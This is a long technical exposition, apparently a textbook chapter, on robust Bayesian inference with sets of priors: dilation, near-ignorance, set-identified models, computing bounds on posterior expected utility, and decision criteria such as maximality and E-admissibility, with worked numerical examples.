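- The base prior's posterior probability for A is 0.967.
- Inside A, the likelihood is highest at θ = 0.8, where 8 heads have a probability of 0.302.
- Outside A, it is highest at θ = 0.5, where 8 heads have a probability of 0.0439.

The upper bound is (0.0791 + 0.0302)/(0.0818 + 0.0302), or about 0.976. The lower bound is 0.0791/(0.0818 + 0.0044), or about 0.918. The coin very probably favours heads, whichever prior in the class is used.

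The prior that gives the lower bound puts 10% probability on the coin being exactly fair, which is sensible. The prior that gives the upper bound is much less reasonable, because it puts 10% on a chance of exactly 0.8, a value nobody would single out before seeing the tosses.

Limiting the contaminations can remove both spikes. In an example from Sivaganesan's *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval* (1993), a child scores 115 on an intelligence test with a standard error of 10, and the base prior for the child's true score is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. With ε = 0.1 and arbitrary contaminations, the formulas above put the probability that the true score exceeds 100 between 0.82 and 0.92. Sivaganesan requires the prior to keep its single peak and its median at 100, which narrows the range to 0.89–0.91.

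### When the data conflict with the prior

The width of the range in the beta class depends on the number of trials but not on their results. Pericchi points out that classes built around a base prior behave differently, becoming more imprecise when the data conflict with it. For example, suppose two analysts both start with a probability of 0.45 to 0.55 that a coin will land heads. One uses beta priors with s = 20 and t from 0.45 to 0.55. The other takes the beta prior with s = 20 and t = 0.5 as a base and allows arbitrary contaminations with ε = 0.1. These are their bounds on the probability of heads on the next toss:

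| Data | Beta class | ε-contamination class |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.450 to 0.550 | 0.450 to 0.550 |
| 5 heads in 10 | 0.467 to 0.533 | 0.488 to 0.512 |
| 10 heads in 10 | 0.633 to 0.700 | 0.658 to 0.987 |

The base prior gave ten heads in a row a probability of only 0.0046. If the contamination is a coin that always lands heads, its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.96. The wide range shows the second analyst that the base prior may be wrong. The first analyst sees no such sign, because every prior in the beta class is equally concentrated near a fair coin.

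### Sets that never learn

Some sets of priors stay as wide as they were, however much data the analyst collects. The simplest is the set of all priors, which, like the class of all beta priors, always contains some strong enough to outweigh the data. Walley proved in general that completely vacuous priors lead to completely vacuous posteriors, as Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) explain in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*.

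Walley's beta class, with s fixed and t anywhere between 0 and 1, was meant to avoid this problem. Before any data, the probability of success on the next trial ranges from 0 to 1, but observations narrow that range because one success rules out θ = 0 and one failure rules out θ = 1. Piatti and colleagues show that this depends on perfect observation. Suppose a researcher wants to know what proportion of a population has a disease, and the test has a small chance of error in each direction. Any number of positive results could then all be false positives, and under a prior with t close enough to 0, they probably are. The probability that the next person is ill therefore continues to range from 0 to 1, however many people the researcher tests and however small the error rates are, as long as they aren't zero.

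With a single prior, ignoring a tiny error rate changes the answer very little, so analysts often ignore it. Piatti and colleagues conclude that doing so is unsafe with near-ignorant sets, and they doubt that such sets are suitable for real problems. The remedy is to exclude the extreme priors. If t runs from 0.1 to 0.9, s = 2, each error rate is 1% and 60 of 100 tests are positive, the range is about 0.59 to 0.61. The researcher then has to defend the limits on t as real beliefs, since the set no longer represents ignorance.

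### Quantities the data cannot pin down

Sometimes the obstacle lies in the likelihood. Suppose a hospital asks 10,000 former patients whether they have recovered. Of these, 4,800 say yes, 3,200 say no, and 2,000 don't reply. The share who recovered could be anything from 48%, if none of the nonrespondents recovered, to 68%, if they all did. A larger survey with the same response rate would leave the same gap.

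Econometricians call the range from 48% to 68% the identified set. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, built a class of priors for such problems. They separate what the data can reveal, φ, from the quantity of interest, θ. In the survey, φ consists of the shares of patients giving each response and θ is the share who recovered. The posterior for θ is

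π(θ | x) = ∫ π(θ | φ) π(φ | x) dφ

The data update beliefs about φ but not π(θ | φ), which covers the patients who didn't reply. The class of priors therefore combines a single prior for φ, whose influence fades as data accumulate, with every π(θ | φ) that keeps θ inside the identified set.

The bounds are then simple to compute. If the identified set runs from l(φ) to u(φ), the posterior mean of θ ranges from the posterior mean of l(φ) to that of u(φ). The lower posterior probability of a claim about θ is the posterior probability that the claim holds for every value in the identified set, and the upper is the posterior probability that it holds for at least one value. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that, under mild conditions, if the true identified set is convex, the range of posterior means converges to that set rather than to a single point.

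More data can even widen the bounds on a claim. If the hospital had written to only 100 patients and received replies in the same proportions, the claim that more than half recovered would have a lower probability of about one third and an upper probability close to 1. With 10,000 patients, the lower probability is close to 0, because the larger survey makes it almost certain that the answer depends on the people who didn't reply.

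A standard analysis doesn't show this dependence. If the analyst assumes that people who didn't reply recovered at the same rate as those who did, the 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% posterior probability of containing the answer) runs from about 0.59 to 0.61. The corresponding interval that holds under every prior in the class runs from about 0.47 to 0.69. Giacomini and Kitagawa measure the prior's contribution as one minus the ratio of the narrower width to the wider one, which gives about 0.9 here. In their own example, a standard model of monetary policy, all the 90% intervals that hold under every prior include zero, so economists learn less from the restrictions they usually impose than single-prior studies suggest. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses the same class to choose policies, because a rule based on one conditional prior would depend on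 that prior even with unlimited data.

### Dilation

An observation can also make a precise probability vague, whatever the observation turns out to be. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and, independently, an event Y either happens or doesn't. Nothing is known about the probability of Y, y, so it can be anything from 0 to 1. A friend who has seen both reports whether they "match", which means that the coin landed heads and Y happened, or the coin landed tails and Y didn't happen. By Bayes' rule,

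P(heads | match) = 0.5y / (0.5y + 0.5(1 − y)) = y

P(heads | no match) = 0.5(1 − y) / (0.5(1 − y) + 0.5y) = 1 − y

Before the friend's report, the probability of heads is exactly 0.5. Afterwards it can be anything from 0 to 1, whether or not the friend reports a match. This is called dilation. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) studies it systematically. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) defines it as the case where every possible observation produces bounds that contain the old ones and extend beyond them on at least one side.

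Each step towards this seemingly paradoxical result is reasonable. Someone who is almost sure that Y happened should take a match as strong evidence of heads, while someone who is almost sure that Y didn't happen should take the same match as strong evidence of tails. The set contains both opinions. In their discussion with the statistician Constantinos Goutis, Wasserman and Seidenfeld agree that conditioning reveals the indeterminacy rather than creating it. The probability of heads together with Y was already imprecise before conditioning, even though the probability of heads was precise.

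Under any single prior, the two possible posteriors average to 0.5, but the extremes come from different priors. The lower bound of 0 comes from y = 0 after a match and from y = 1 after a mismatch. Combining these two posteriors would imply a prior probability of 0 for heads, which no prior in the set allows. For problems where all the priors give the data the same probability, *Partially Identified Ambiguity* proves that such combinations stay within the original set exactly when the set has a structure like that of Giacomini and Kitagawa's class. That class leaves beliefs open only within each identified set.

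Dilation requires that the evidence raise the probability of an event under some priors and lower it under others. If y is between 0.6 and 0.9, a match puts the probability of heads between 0.6 and 0.9, and a mismatch puts it between 0.1 and 0.4. These ranges are less precise than 0.5, but a match raises the probability under every prior and a mismatch lowers it, so this isn't dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that when an observation with two possible results dilates an event, the set must include a prior under which the two are independent, which here is y = 0.5.

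It can also happen with ordinary data. Suppose an expert splits the possible values of a coin's chance of heads into three equal ranges and gives each a probability of one third, but doesn't say how the probability is spread within each range. After a single toss, the probability that the chance of heads lies in the middle range can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, whether the coin lands heads or tails. If the expert had spread the probability evenly within each range, it would have stayed at one third.

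The choice of class therefore matters. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that when the base prior is continuous, an ε-contamination class with arbitrary contaminations always dilates some event, however small ε is. Among the usual classes built around a uniform prior, only density-ratio classes never dilate. But any set that is imprecise about one event, even a density-ratio class, will dilate another once the problem also includes suitable independent coin tosses.

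Larger samples don't always help either. Classical theorems show that, under certain conditions, people with different priors come to agree in the long run. Stewart and Nielsen note in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* that Seidenfeld and his coauthors studied dilation partly because they saw a contrast with this result. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) finds that in certain robust Bayesian models dilation persists as the data accumulate. If the set is wide only because the analyst has not finished questioning the expert, further questions can remove the dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld had no measure of how often dilation affects the events that matter in practice, and advised robust Bayesians neither to worry about it nor to dismiss it.

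### Discarding priors that predicted badly

Updating every prior keeps those that made the data almost impossible, and these can determine the bounds. Cattaneo gives an example in which a quantity is 1, 2 or 3, and the set contains every prior with a mean of at least 1.99. The analyst then learns that the quantity isn't 2. One of the priors put 99% on 2 and 1% on 1, so its posterior mean is 1, and that becomes the lower bound. If the analyst had required a prior mean of at least 2.01, the lower bound would have been 2.01, so a tiny change in the set moves the bound by about half the scale. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, trace a more general instability to the same cause and describe it as an extreme form of dilation.

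One response is to keep only the priors that gave the data the highest probability, then apply Bayes' rule to those. Economists call this maximum likelihood updating, and statisticians call it Type-II maximum likelihood. Berger and Berliner use it to select a single prior from an ε-contamination class. In the medical example, if the prior probability of disease is p, the probability of a negative test is 0.9 − 0.6p. If p runs from 0.25 to 0.75, the rule keeps only 0.25 after a negative test, and the posterior is exactly 0.1. A single negative result therefore removes all disagreement about the probability of disease, even though the test misses 30% of people who have it.

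A milder version keeps every prior that gave the data at least a fraction α of the highest probability any prior in the set gave them. With α = 0.5, the lower bound in Cattaneo's example becomes 1.98 instead of 1, and the jump disappears. The rule would also let the near-ignorant researcher learn from an imperfect test, because priors that attribute 60 positive results to error gave those results a tiny probability. It uses how well each prior predicted the data, which ordinary updating of a set ignores, without needing the starting weights that a second-order model requires.

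But the answer can depend on the value of α, which is hard to justify. Suppose treatment is worth 0.7 in the medical example. Setting α = 0.8 removes priors above 0.5 and leaves posteriors from 0.1 to 0.25, so the doctor should not treat. Setting α = 0.6 keeps every prior, so the posteriors run from 0.1 to 0.5 and don't determine whether to treat.

Discarding priors can also produce beliefs that are predictably wrong. Suppose two specialists both think a drug has a 72% chance of working:

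- The first expects a genetic test to be positive with probability 0.9, and thinks the drug works for 80% of people who test positive and nobody else.
- The second expects it to be negative with probability 0.9, and thinks the drug works for 80% of people who test negative and nobody else.

Under maximum likelihood updating, a positive result leaves only the first specialist's prior and a negative result leaves only the second's, so the probability that the drug works rises to 0.8 either way. Someone who followed this rule could sell, for $0.72, a promise to pay $1 if the drug works, then buy it back for $0.80 after the test, losing 8 cents whatever happened.

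Updating both priors gives a range from 0 to 0.8 after either result. This is dilation, but it can't cause such a loss. Under each prior, the average of the possible posteriors equals the prior probability, so the lower bound cannot rise after every result and the upper bound cannot fall after every result. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) treats dilation as a reason to look for rules that can narrow the bounds whatever the result, but the drug example shows how such rules can go wrong.

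Other rules give results that differ even more. Dempster's rule, which *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* compares with the generalized Bayes rule, gets its upper bound by dividing the largest joint probability of the event and the data by the largest probability of the data. In the drug example, this bound is also 0.8. The Geometric rule gets its lower bound by dividing the smallest joint probability by the smallest probability of the data, which gives 0 in the same example.

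Discarding priors also doesn't help when they all predicted the data equally well. A match has a probability of 0.5 whatever the value of y, so the coin's probability of heads still dilates to the whole range from 0 to 1. The priors in Giacomini and Kitagawa's class differ only in what they assume about the patients who didn't reply, so no reply can be evidence against any of them. In large classes, the rule may also favour the least believable priors. For example, after ten heads in a row, the contamination that predicted best is the one that puts all its probability on a coin that always lands heads.

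Updating every prior is therefore the safer default, but the analyst should also report m(x) for the priors that produce the bounds. For 8 heads in 10 tosses with a uniform base prior, m(x) was 0.086 for the prior behind the lower bound and 0.112 for the prior behind the upper bound, so neither fit the data poorly. For 10 heads in 10 tosses with the stronger base prior, the values were 0.005 and 0.104. A gap this large is a good reason to ask the decision maker whether the prior behind the lower bound still belongs in the set.

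## Computing the bounds on posterior expected utility

For an option d, a prior π and a utility function u, the posterior expected utility is

EU(d; π, u) = Σ p(x | θ) π(θ) u(d, θ) / Σ p(x | θ) π(θ)

Both sums run over the states. The likelihood p(x | θ) stays fixed while π and u range over their sets, and the analyst wants the smallest and largest values of the whole expression. The sets usually have infinitely many members, but in many problems the analyst only has to check a few of them.

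### Why the corners are enough

For a fixed prior, posterior expected utility is a weighted average of utilities, so it is linear in the utility function u. For a fixed u, it is a ratio of two sums that are each linear in the prior.

Suppose each set is a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty* (2022) notes that a set of priors has finitely many corners if there are finitely many states and the constraints are bounds on probabilities or averages. A linear function on a polytope reaches its lowest value at a corner. Posterior expected utility is a ratio, but it does too, because its value under a mixture of two priors lies between its values under those priors.

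The analyst can therefore start from any prior and utility function that together give the lowest posterior expected utility, move the utility function to a corner of its set without raising that value, and then do the same with the prior. So the lower bound is the lowest value among the pairs of corners, and the upper bound is the highest.

This argument requires separate sets for probabilities and utilities, because it varies one input while holding the other fixed. It can fail under the earlier joint constraint u ≥ p, where the probability p of state 1 is between 0.1 and 0.3 and the utility u of the middle outcome is between 0.1 and 0.4. An option that gives the middle outcome in state 1 and a 40% chance of the best outcome in state 2 has expected utility pu + 0.4(1 − p). Its lowest value at the four corners of the allowed region is 0.37, but its value at p = u = 0.2 is 0.36.

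### A worked example with an alarm

An operator thinks the probability that a machine has a fault is between 0.1 and 0.3. An alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if there is a fault and 0.2 if there isn't. After the alarm sounds, the probability of a fault, p, is between 0.08/0.26 ≈ 0.308 and 0.24/0.38 ≈ 0.632.

Shutting the machine down is worth w, which lies between 0.5 and 0.7, whether or not there is a fault. Continuing is worth 1 without a fault and 0 with one, so its expected utility is 1 − p. Slowing down is worth w − 0.05. Each set has two corners, which give four pairs:

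| p | w | Shutting down | Slowing down | Continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.308 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.692 |
| 0.308 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.692 |
| 0.632 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.368 |
| 0.632 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.368 |

Shutting down is therefore worth 0.5 to 0.7, slowing down 0.45 to 0.65, and continuing 0.368 to 0.692. The intervals for shutting down and slowing down overlap, but shutting down is better by exactly 0.05 under every pair. Subtracting one interval from the other would give a difference of −0.15 to 0.25, but those extremes use w = 0.5 for one option and w = 0.7 for the other, which no single utility function allows.

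The analyst should therefore bound the difference in expected utility between options as well as the expected utility of each. This only requires replacing u(d, θ) in the formula with u(d, θ) − u(d′, θ), where d′ is the other option, and checking the same corners. The expected utility of shutting down minus that of continuing ranges from −0.192 to 0.332, so which option is better depends on the pair of prior and utility function.

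Comparing every pair of options takes more computation than bounding each option's level separately. With n options, there are 2n bounds on levels, while Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, count up to n² − n optimisation problems for the differences. For six options, that is 12 bounds on levels and up to 30 problems for the differences. Danielson, Ekenberg and colleagues, in *The DecideIT Decision Tool*, describe software built around these differences, which they call the strength of one option relative to another.

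A similar mistake can occur when applying Bayes' rule. When DecideIT reverses a link between two uncertain events, it divides the smallest numerator by the largest denominator to get the lower bound, and the largest numerator by the smallest denominator to get the upper bound. In the alarm example, this would put the probability of a fault between 0.08/0.38 = 0.211 and 0.24/0.26 = 0.923. The true range is about half as wide, because the numerator and denominator must use the same prior. Danielson and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and let users turn off the automatic calculation.

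### Turning the ratio into linear problems

The number of combinations of corners can grow quickly. Cozman uses a model of a car with 17 variables, two of which, the age of the battery and whether the lights work, have imprecise probabilities. Each of these two has a set of probabilities with two corners, so four ordinary Bayesian calculations are enough. If the car doesn't start, the probability that the battery has good power is between 0.704 and 0.730. With twenty such sets, there would be more than a million combinations.

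An optimisation program can find the best corner without listing them all, but standard linear programs can't handle a ratio directly. One solution is to guess a value k for the lower bound and look at

Σ p(x | θ) π(θ) [u(d, θ) − k]

This expression is linear in the prior. As long as the data have positive probability under every prior in the set, the expression is positive for all of these priors exactly when the posterior expected utility is above k for all of them. In Lavine's bracketing method, which Cozman applies to networks of variables, the analyst raises k if the expression's minimum over the set is positive and lowers k if the minimum is negative.

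To find the lower bound on the posterior expected utility of continuing after the alarm, let q be the prior probability of a fault. With k = 0.5, the expression is 0.1 − 0.5q. Its minimum is −0.05, at q = 0.3, so the lower bound is below 0.5. With k = 0.25, the minimum is 0.045, so the bound is above 0.25. Repeatedly halving the interval between these two values of k converges to 0.368.

A method that Dinkelbach published in 1967 usually finds the bound faster than halving the interval. The analyst takes the prior that gave the minimum and uses its posterior expected utility as the next k. The first guess of 0.5 led to q = 0.3, where the posterior expected utility of continuing is 0.14/0.38, or about 0.368. With that value as k, the minimum is zero, so the lower bound is about 0.368.

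The analyst can also convert the ratio into a single linear program whose unknowns are the prior probabilities, each divided by the total probability of the data. The denominator then becomes 1, and linear constraints on the prior remain linear. *Identifying the Effects of a Program Offer* (2017) credits this conversion to Charnes and Cooper and states that the set must be non-empty and bounded and the denominator always positive. *Irrelevance and Independence Relations in Quasi-Bayesian Networks* (2013) recommends checking that the lower probability of the data is above zero, which ensures that the denominator is positive.

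The analyst can check whether one option is better than another under every prior by solving one linear program for each utility function, without using any of these methods. The denominator of the difference in posterior expected utility is positive, so the sign of the difference depends only on the numerator.

### When priors and utilities both vary

If the analyst optimises over priors and utilities together, the numerator contains products of unknowns. The thesis *Bilinear optimization in computational decision analysis* describes such problems as non-convex and says that no existing general-purpose method solves them effectively.

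A search that alternates between finding the worst prior for a given utility function and the worst utility function for that prior can stop before it reaches the minimum. Suppose a plan for an old bridge would preserve only its traffic capacity in state 1 and only its appearance in state 2. If state 1 has probability p, capacity has weight k and appearance has weight 1 − k, the plan is worth pk + (1 − p)(1 − k). Let p range from 0.3 to 0.8 and k from 0.3 to 0.6. At p = 0.3 and k = 0.6 the plan is worth 0.46, and changing either number alone raises its value. The true minimum is 0.38, at p = 0.8 and k = 0.3. The analyst should therefore check all the corners if possible, or use a method that searches the whole region.

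A simpler method often works. If the utilities can all take their lowest values at once, those values give the lower bound for every option, whatever the prior, so only the prior remains to be found. Danielson and colleagues use a similar idea to replace the products with linear expressions, and say that it works for most of the problems their software handles. It doesn't work for differences between options that share an outcome, because a lower utility for that outcome can reduce the value of both options.

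The problem of the broker and the six investments, which Rios Insua published in 1990, has this structure. The broker's ranges for the probabilities are:

| Market activity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| very low | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| low | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| medium | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| high | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Because the broker also considers the two lower levels at least as likely as the two higher ones, medium and high markets together have a probability of at most 0.5. Medium has a probability of at least 0.1, so high can't exceed 0.4, and its stated limit of 0.6 has no effect.

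The utilities of the five payoffs between the best and the worst have ranges of 0.85 to 0.95, 0.80 to 0.90, 0.75 to 0.85, 0.60 to 0.75, and 0.30 to 0.60, and a larger payoff can't have a lower utility than a smaller one. The set of priors has 10 corners and the set of utilities has 44, which makes 440 pairs. The lower bound for any single investment can be computed from only 10 of these pairs, because all the utilities can be at their lower limits together.

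The four survivors are investments 1, 2, 4 and 6. To find them, the analyst has to search the whole of both sets, for each investment, for a prior and a utility function under which it is at least as good as the other five. Checking only the corners could miss a survivor, because an option can be best in the middle of a set without being best at any corner, as the half dose was in the medical example.

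### Quantities with infinitely many values

If the unknown quantity can take any value in a range, a set of priors can have infinitely many corners, but these extreme priors may still have a simple form. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *Fixed-Point Characterisations of Extremal Distributions under Partial Distributional Constraints*, study sets of priors that fix the probability of each of n ranges. They show that the analyst can find the bound by considering only priors that put each range's probability on a single point. If the set also fixes q averages, these priors need at most q more points.

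For a given k, the analyst can choose each point separately by finding where in its range p(x | θ)[u(d, θ) − k] is smallest. The resulting prior gives a new k, and the process repeats.

Suppose an engineer assigns probability 0.9 to a component having a failure rate of at most 1%, and specifies nothing else about the rate. The component then works 100 times in a row. The next use has utility 1 if the component works and 0 if it fails. The prior that minimizes posterior expected utility puts 0.9 on a failure rate of 1% and 0.1 on a rate of about 2%. A rate above 2% would make the next use more likely to fail, but would also make 100 successes much less likely. The lower bound on expected utility is about 0.990, up from 0.891 before the trials.

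### Parametric sets and simulation

Corner arguments don't apply directly to a parametric set of priors, such as all normal priors whose standard deviation lies in some range. A mixture of two normal distributions isn't normal, so posterior expected utility may reach its extreme value at a standard deviation inside the range.

For example, suppose a bet pays 1 if θ is between 1 and 2 and 0 otherwise. The prior for θ is normal with mean 0, and a measurement with a standard error of 1 gives 3. The bet is then worth about 0.18 if the prior's standard deviation is 0.5, 0.52 if it is 1, and 0.19 if it is 3. An analyst who tried only 0.5 and 3 would miss most of the variation.

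The analyst can instead try many priors from the set, but any finite selection gives a range inside the true one. In the alarm example, the lowest of ten random priors between 0.1 and 0.3 is on average about 0.118 and the highest about 0.282. The probability of a fault would then seem to range from about 0.35 to 0.61 instead of 0.31 to 0.63. The error gets worse with many unknown quantities. With ten independent ranges, a random draw has one chance in ten billion of falling in the worst tenth of every one. Troffaes (2018), in *Imprecise Monte Carlo simulation and iterative importance sampling*, warns that such sampling generally isn't conservative, so an optimiser should search for the extremes instead.

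If there is no formula for the posterior, the analyst also has to estimate each expected utility from random draws. This causes an error in the opposite direction, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Suppose an option has an expected utility of 0.5 under every prior, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. If each prior gets its own independent draws, the lowest estimate averages about 0.47 with ten priors and about 0.45 with a hundred. Decadt, de Cooman and De Bock (2019), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for Imprecise Probabilities*, prove that the bias shrinks as the number of draws per prior increases, but adding priors with their own independent draws can make it worse. The two errors may partly cancel, but the analyst can't rely on this.

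Decadt and colleagues recommend using the same draws for every prior. One way to do this is importance sampling. The analyst draws values θ₁, …, θ_N from the posterior of one reference prior π₀, and estimates the expected utility under any other prior π by

EU(d; π, u) ≈ Σ wᵢ u(d, θᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = π(θᵢ) / π₀(θᵢ)

The likelihood cancels out of the weights, so the analyst can change the prior without new draws. The estimates for different priors also tend to be wrong in the same direction, which reduces the bias in the minimum. But if π is very different from π₀, a few draws get most of the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable. Troffaes therefore repeats the process, using the worst prior found so far to choose a new reference distribution.

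Troffaes also gives a way to check the remaining error. The method uses one set of draws to find the prior with the lowest estimated value, and a second, independent set to re-estimate the value under that prior. If the estimate for each prior is unbiased, the first estimate averages at or below the true lower bound and the second averages at or above it. In the example with ten equal priors, the two would average 0.47 and 0.50. The weighted formula above is only approximately unbiased, but its bias shrinks as the number of draws grows.

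### How quickly more data narrow the bounds

In the alarm example, a second alarm could settle the choice. If it is independent of the first and also sounds, the probability of a fault rises to between 0.64 and 0.87. The expected utility of continuing is then at most 0.36, while the utility of shutting down, w, is still between 0.5 and 0.7, so shutting down is better under every pair of prior and utility function.

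Abraham and Cadre (2004), in *Asymptotic Global Robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory*, study how fast disagreement shrinks when the prior is fixed and the loss function varies. They measure disagreement by the distance between the best actions, the range of expected losses for a given action, and the largest regret. Regret is the extra expected loss from using a convenient loss function to choose an action when another loss function in the class is correct.

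In one example, the analyst estimates a quantity whose posterior is normal. The loss is half the squared error, multiplied by a factor that can vary between two limits and can differ for overestimates and underestimates. If the limits are 1 and 3 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.5, the best estimates span about 0.44, and the expected loss of choosing the posterior mean varies by 0.25. With about four times as many observations, the standard deviation halves, the span falls to 0.22, and the variation in expected loss falls to about 0.06. The span shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, while the regret and the range of expected losses shrink in proportion to 1/n.

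Abraham and Cadre find the same rates for wider classes of losses, under conditions that include smoothness. If the losses are smooth and depend only on the error, the best actions can converge faster than 1/√n. The factor in the example changes abruptly when the error changes sign, which slows convergence.

Some of these results also apply to priors, because changing the prior from π₀ to π has the same effect on the best action as multiplying the loss by π/π₀. But the set of priors must not be too irregular. Abraham and Cadre point out that convergence is slower in classes that allow spikes. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, found that some measures of sensitivity to small changes in the prior even grow with more data, at a rate of n^(k/2) for k unknown quantities. Suitable restrictions on the class of priors improve this behaviour.

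More data also can't remove disagreement about the best decision that would remain if the truth were known. In another example from Abraham and Cadre, a dam costs 10 units per metre of height, and a flood costs 100 units for each metre by which the water rises above it. They allow the true loss to differ from this formula. After 100 simulated floods with an average peak of about 2 m, the best height is 4.5 m under the original formula, but ranges from 2.7 to 7.7 m across the losses they allow. Choosing 4.5 m could mean a regret of up to 19.5 units. Even if the analyst knew the distribution of floods exactly, the best heights would span about 5 m, so the analyst has to find out more about the costs to narrow that range.

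## Reading the bounds: which options stay and which go

In the alarm example, the ranges for all three options overlapped, but the operator could still reject slowing down because shutting down was better under every pair of prior and utility function. An analyst who looked only at the ranges would have kept slowing down as an option. The options that stay therefore depend on both the bounds and the criterion the analyst applies.

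### Five criteria

Three common criteria reject options and may leave several:

- Interval dominance: reject option d if its upper expected utility is below the lower expected utility of some other option.
- Maximality: reject d if some other option e has a higher expected utility than d under every admitted pair. It has to be the same e throughout.
- E-admissibility: reject d if, under every admitted pair, at least one other option has a higher expected utility. The better option may differ from pair to pair.

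Two more criteria usually pick a single option:

- Γ-maximin: choose the option with the highest lower expected utility.
- Γ-maximax: choose the option with the highest upper expected utility.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares all five on a set of bets about a coin. The probability of heads, p, is between 0.28 and 0.7, and the payoffs are utilities.

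| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | keep | keep | keep |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | keep | keep | keep |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | keep | keep | keep |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | reject | reject | reject |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | keep | keep | reject |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | keep | reject | reject |

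Option 4 fails every test because it is worth at most 2.30, while option 5 is always worth 2.35. Option 6's range overlaps all the others, but option 1 is better by at least 0.02 at every admitted value of p. No single option beats option 5 at every admitted value of p, but option 2 beats it when p is below about 0.41 and option 3 does when p is above 0.35. At least one of them is therefore always better than option 5, so option 5 isn't E-admissible. It is still the Γ-maximin choice because it has the highest lower bound, while option 2 is the Γ-maximax choice.

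Troffaes proves that these relations hold in general:

Γ-maximax ⇒ E-admissible ⇒ maximal ⇒ survives interval dominance

Γ-maximin ⇒ maximal

If d has the highest upper expected utility, no other option can do better under the prior-utility pair that gives d that value, so d is best under at least one pair. If an option is best under one pair, no single rival beats it under every pair, so it is maximal. If d's upper bound is below e's lower bound, e is better under every pair, so maximality rejects everything that interval dominance rejects. If e is better than d under every pair, e also has the higher lower bound, so Γ-maximin can't pick d.

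The argument about Γ-maximin requires the set of priors to include its end points. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues consider a probability that is above 0.4 but can be arbitrarily close to it. A bet that pays 1 with that probability is better than a sure 0.4 under every prior, but both have a lower bound of 0.4, so Γ-maximin treats them as equal.

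Troffaes also removes any option that is never better than another and is worse in at least one state. Without this step, such an option could survive if some prior gives zero probability to the states in which it is worse.

These relations suggest applying interval dominance first, then maximality, then E-admissibility. Interval dominance needs only two numbers for each option, so Troffaes recommends it as a quick first filter, even for an analyst who prefers a stricter criterion. It is also the only one of the three criteria that an analyst can apply to published ranges without access to the underlying sets. Maximality requires the differences between options. To check E-admissibility with a single utility function, the analyst can solve one linear program per option, looking for an admitted prior under which that option does at least as well as all the others.

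None of the three guarantees a short list. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) points out that maximality can leave anything from one option to all of them, which is little help when there are many options or each takes a lot of resources to check.

### Two bets and a sure payment

Schervish and colleagues use a smaller example to show how three of the criteria differ. Option f pays 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, option g pays the reverse, and option h pays 0.4 in either state. The probability of state 1, p, is between 0.25 and 0.75. The expected utilities of f and g are p and 1 − p, so both range from 0.25 to 0.75.

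Γ-maximin picks h because it has the highest worst-case expected utility, 0.4 compared with 0.25. E-admissibility rejects only h, which is never best because at least one of f and g is worth 0.5 or more at every value of p. Maximality keeps all three options because f is worse than h when p is below 0.4, and g is worse than h when p is above 0.6.

Now suppose h gives a utility of 0.6, and the decision maker admits only the end points, 0.25 and 0.75. The best option is g at 0.25 and f at 0.75, with an expected utility of 0.75 in each case, so h is not E-admissible, although it is still maximal. If the decision maker admits the whole interval, h is best whenever p is between 0.4 and 0.6, so it becomes E-admissible.

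Filling in the interval can change which options are E-admissible, as it did with the half dose in the medical example, but it doesn't change which are maximal.

Troffaes, in *Decision making under severe uncertainty & applications in classification and risk analysis*, a set of teaching slides, gives a business example. A company thinks that demand for its product will increase with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. It can buy machinery, pay for overtime or do nothing. These are the expected profits in thousands of pounds:

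| Probability of an increase | Machinery | Overtime | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 350 | 360 | 370 |
| 0.65 | 377 | 378 | 370 |
| 0.8 | 404 | 396 | 370 |

Overtime is best when the probability is between about 0.58 and 0.67, so an analyst who checked only 0.5 and 0.8 would wrongly conclude that it is never best.

### Narrowing the set

Suppose the company does more market research and narrows the probability to between 0.6 and 0.65. Machinery is then worth 368 to 377, overtime 372 to 378, and doing nothing 370. Interval dominance rejects doing nothing but keeps machinery. Maximality also rejects machinery, because overtime is worth 1 to 4 more throughout the new range. This leaves only overtime, even though the company still doesn't know the exact probability.

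When the new set lies inside the old one and the options stay the same, interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility may reject more options, but they never bring back one they have already rejected. Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax can pick an option they previously rejected. Before the research, Γ-maximin would have picked doing nothing and Γ-maximax would have picked machinery, but afterwards both pick overtime.

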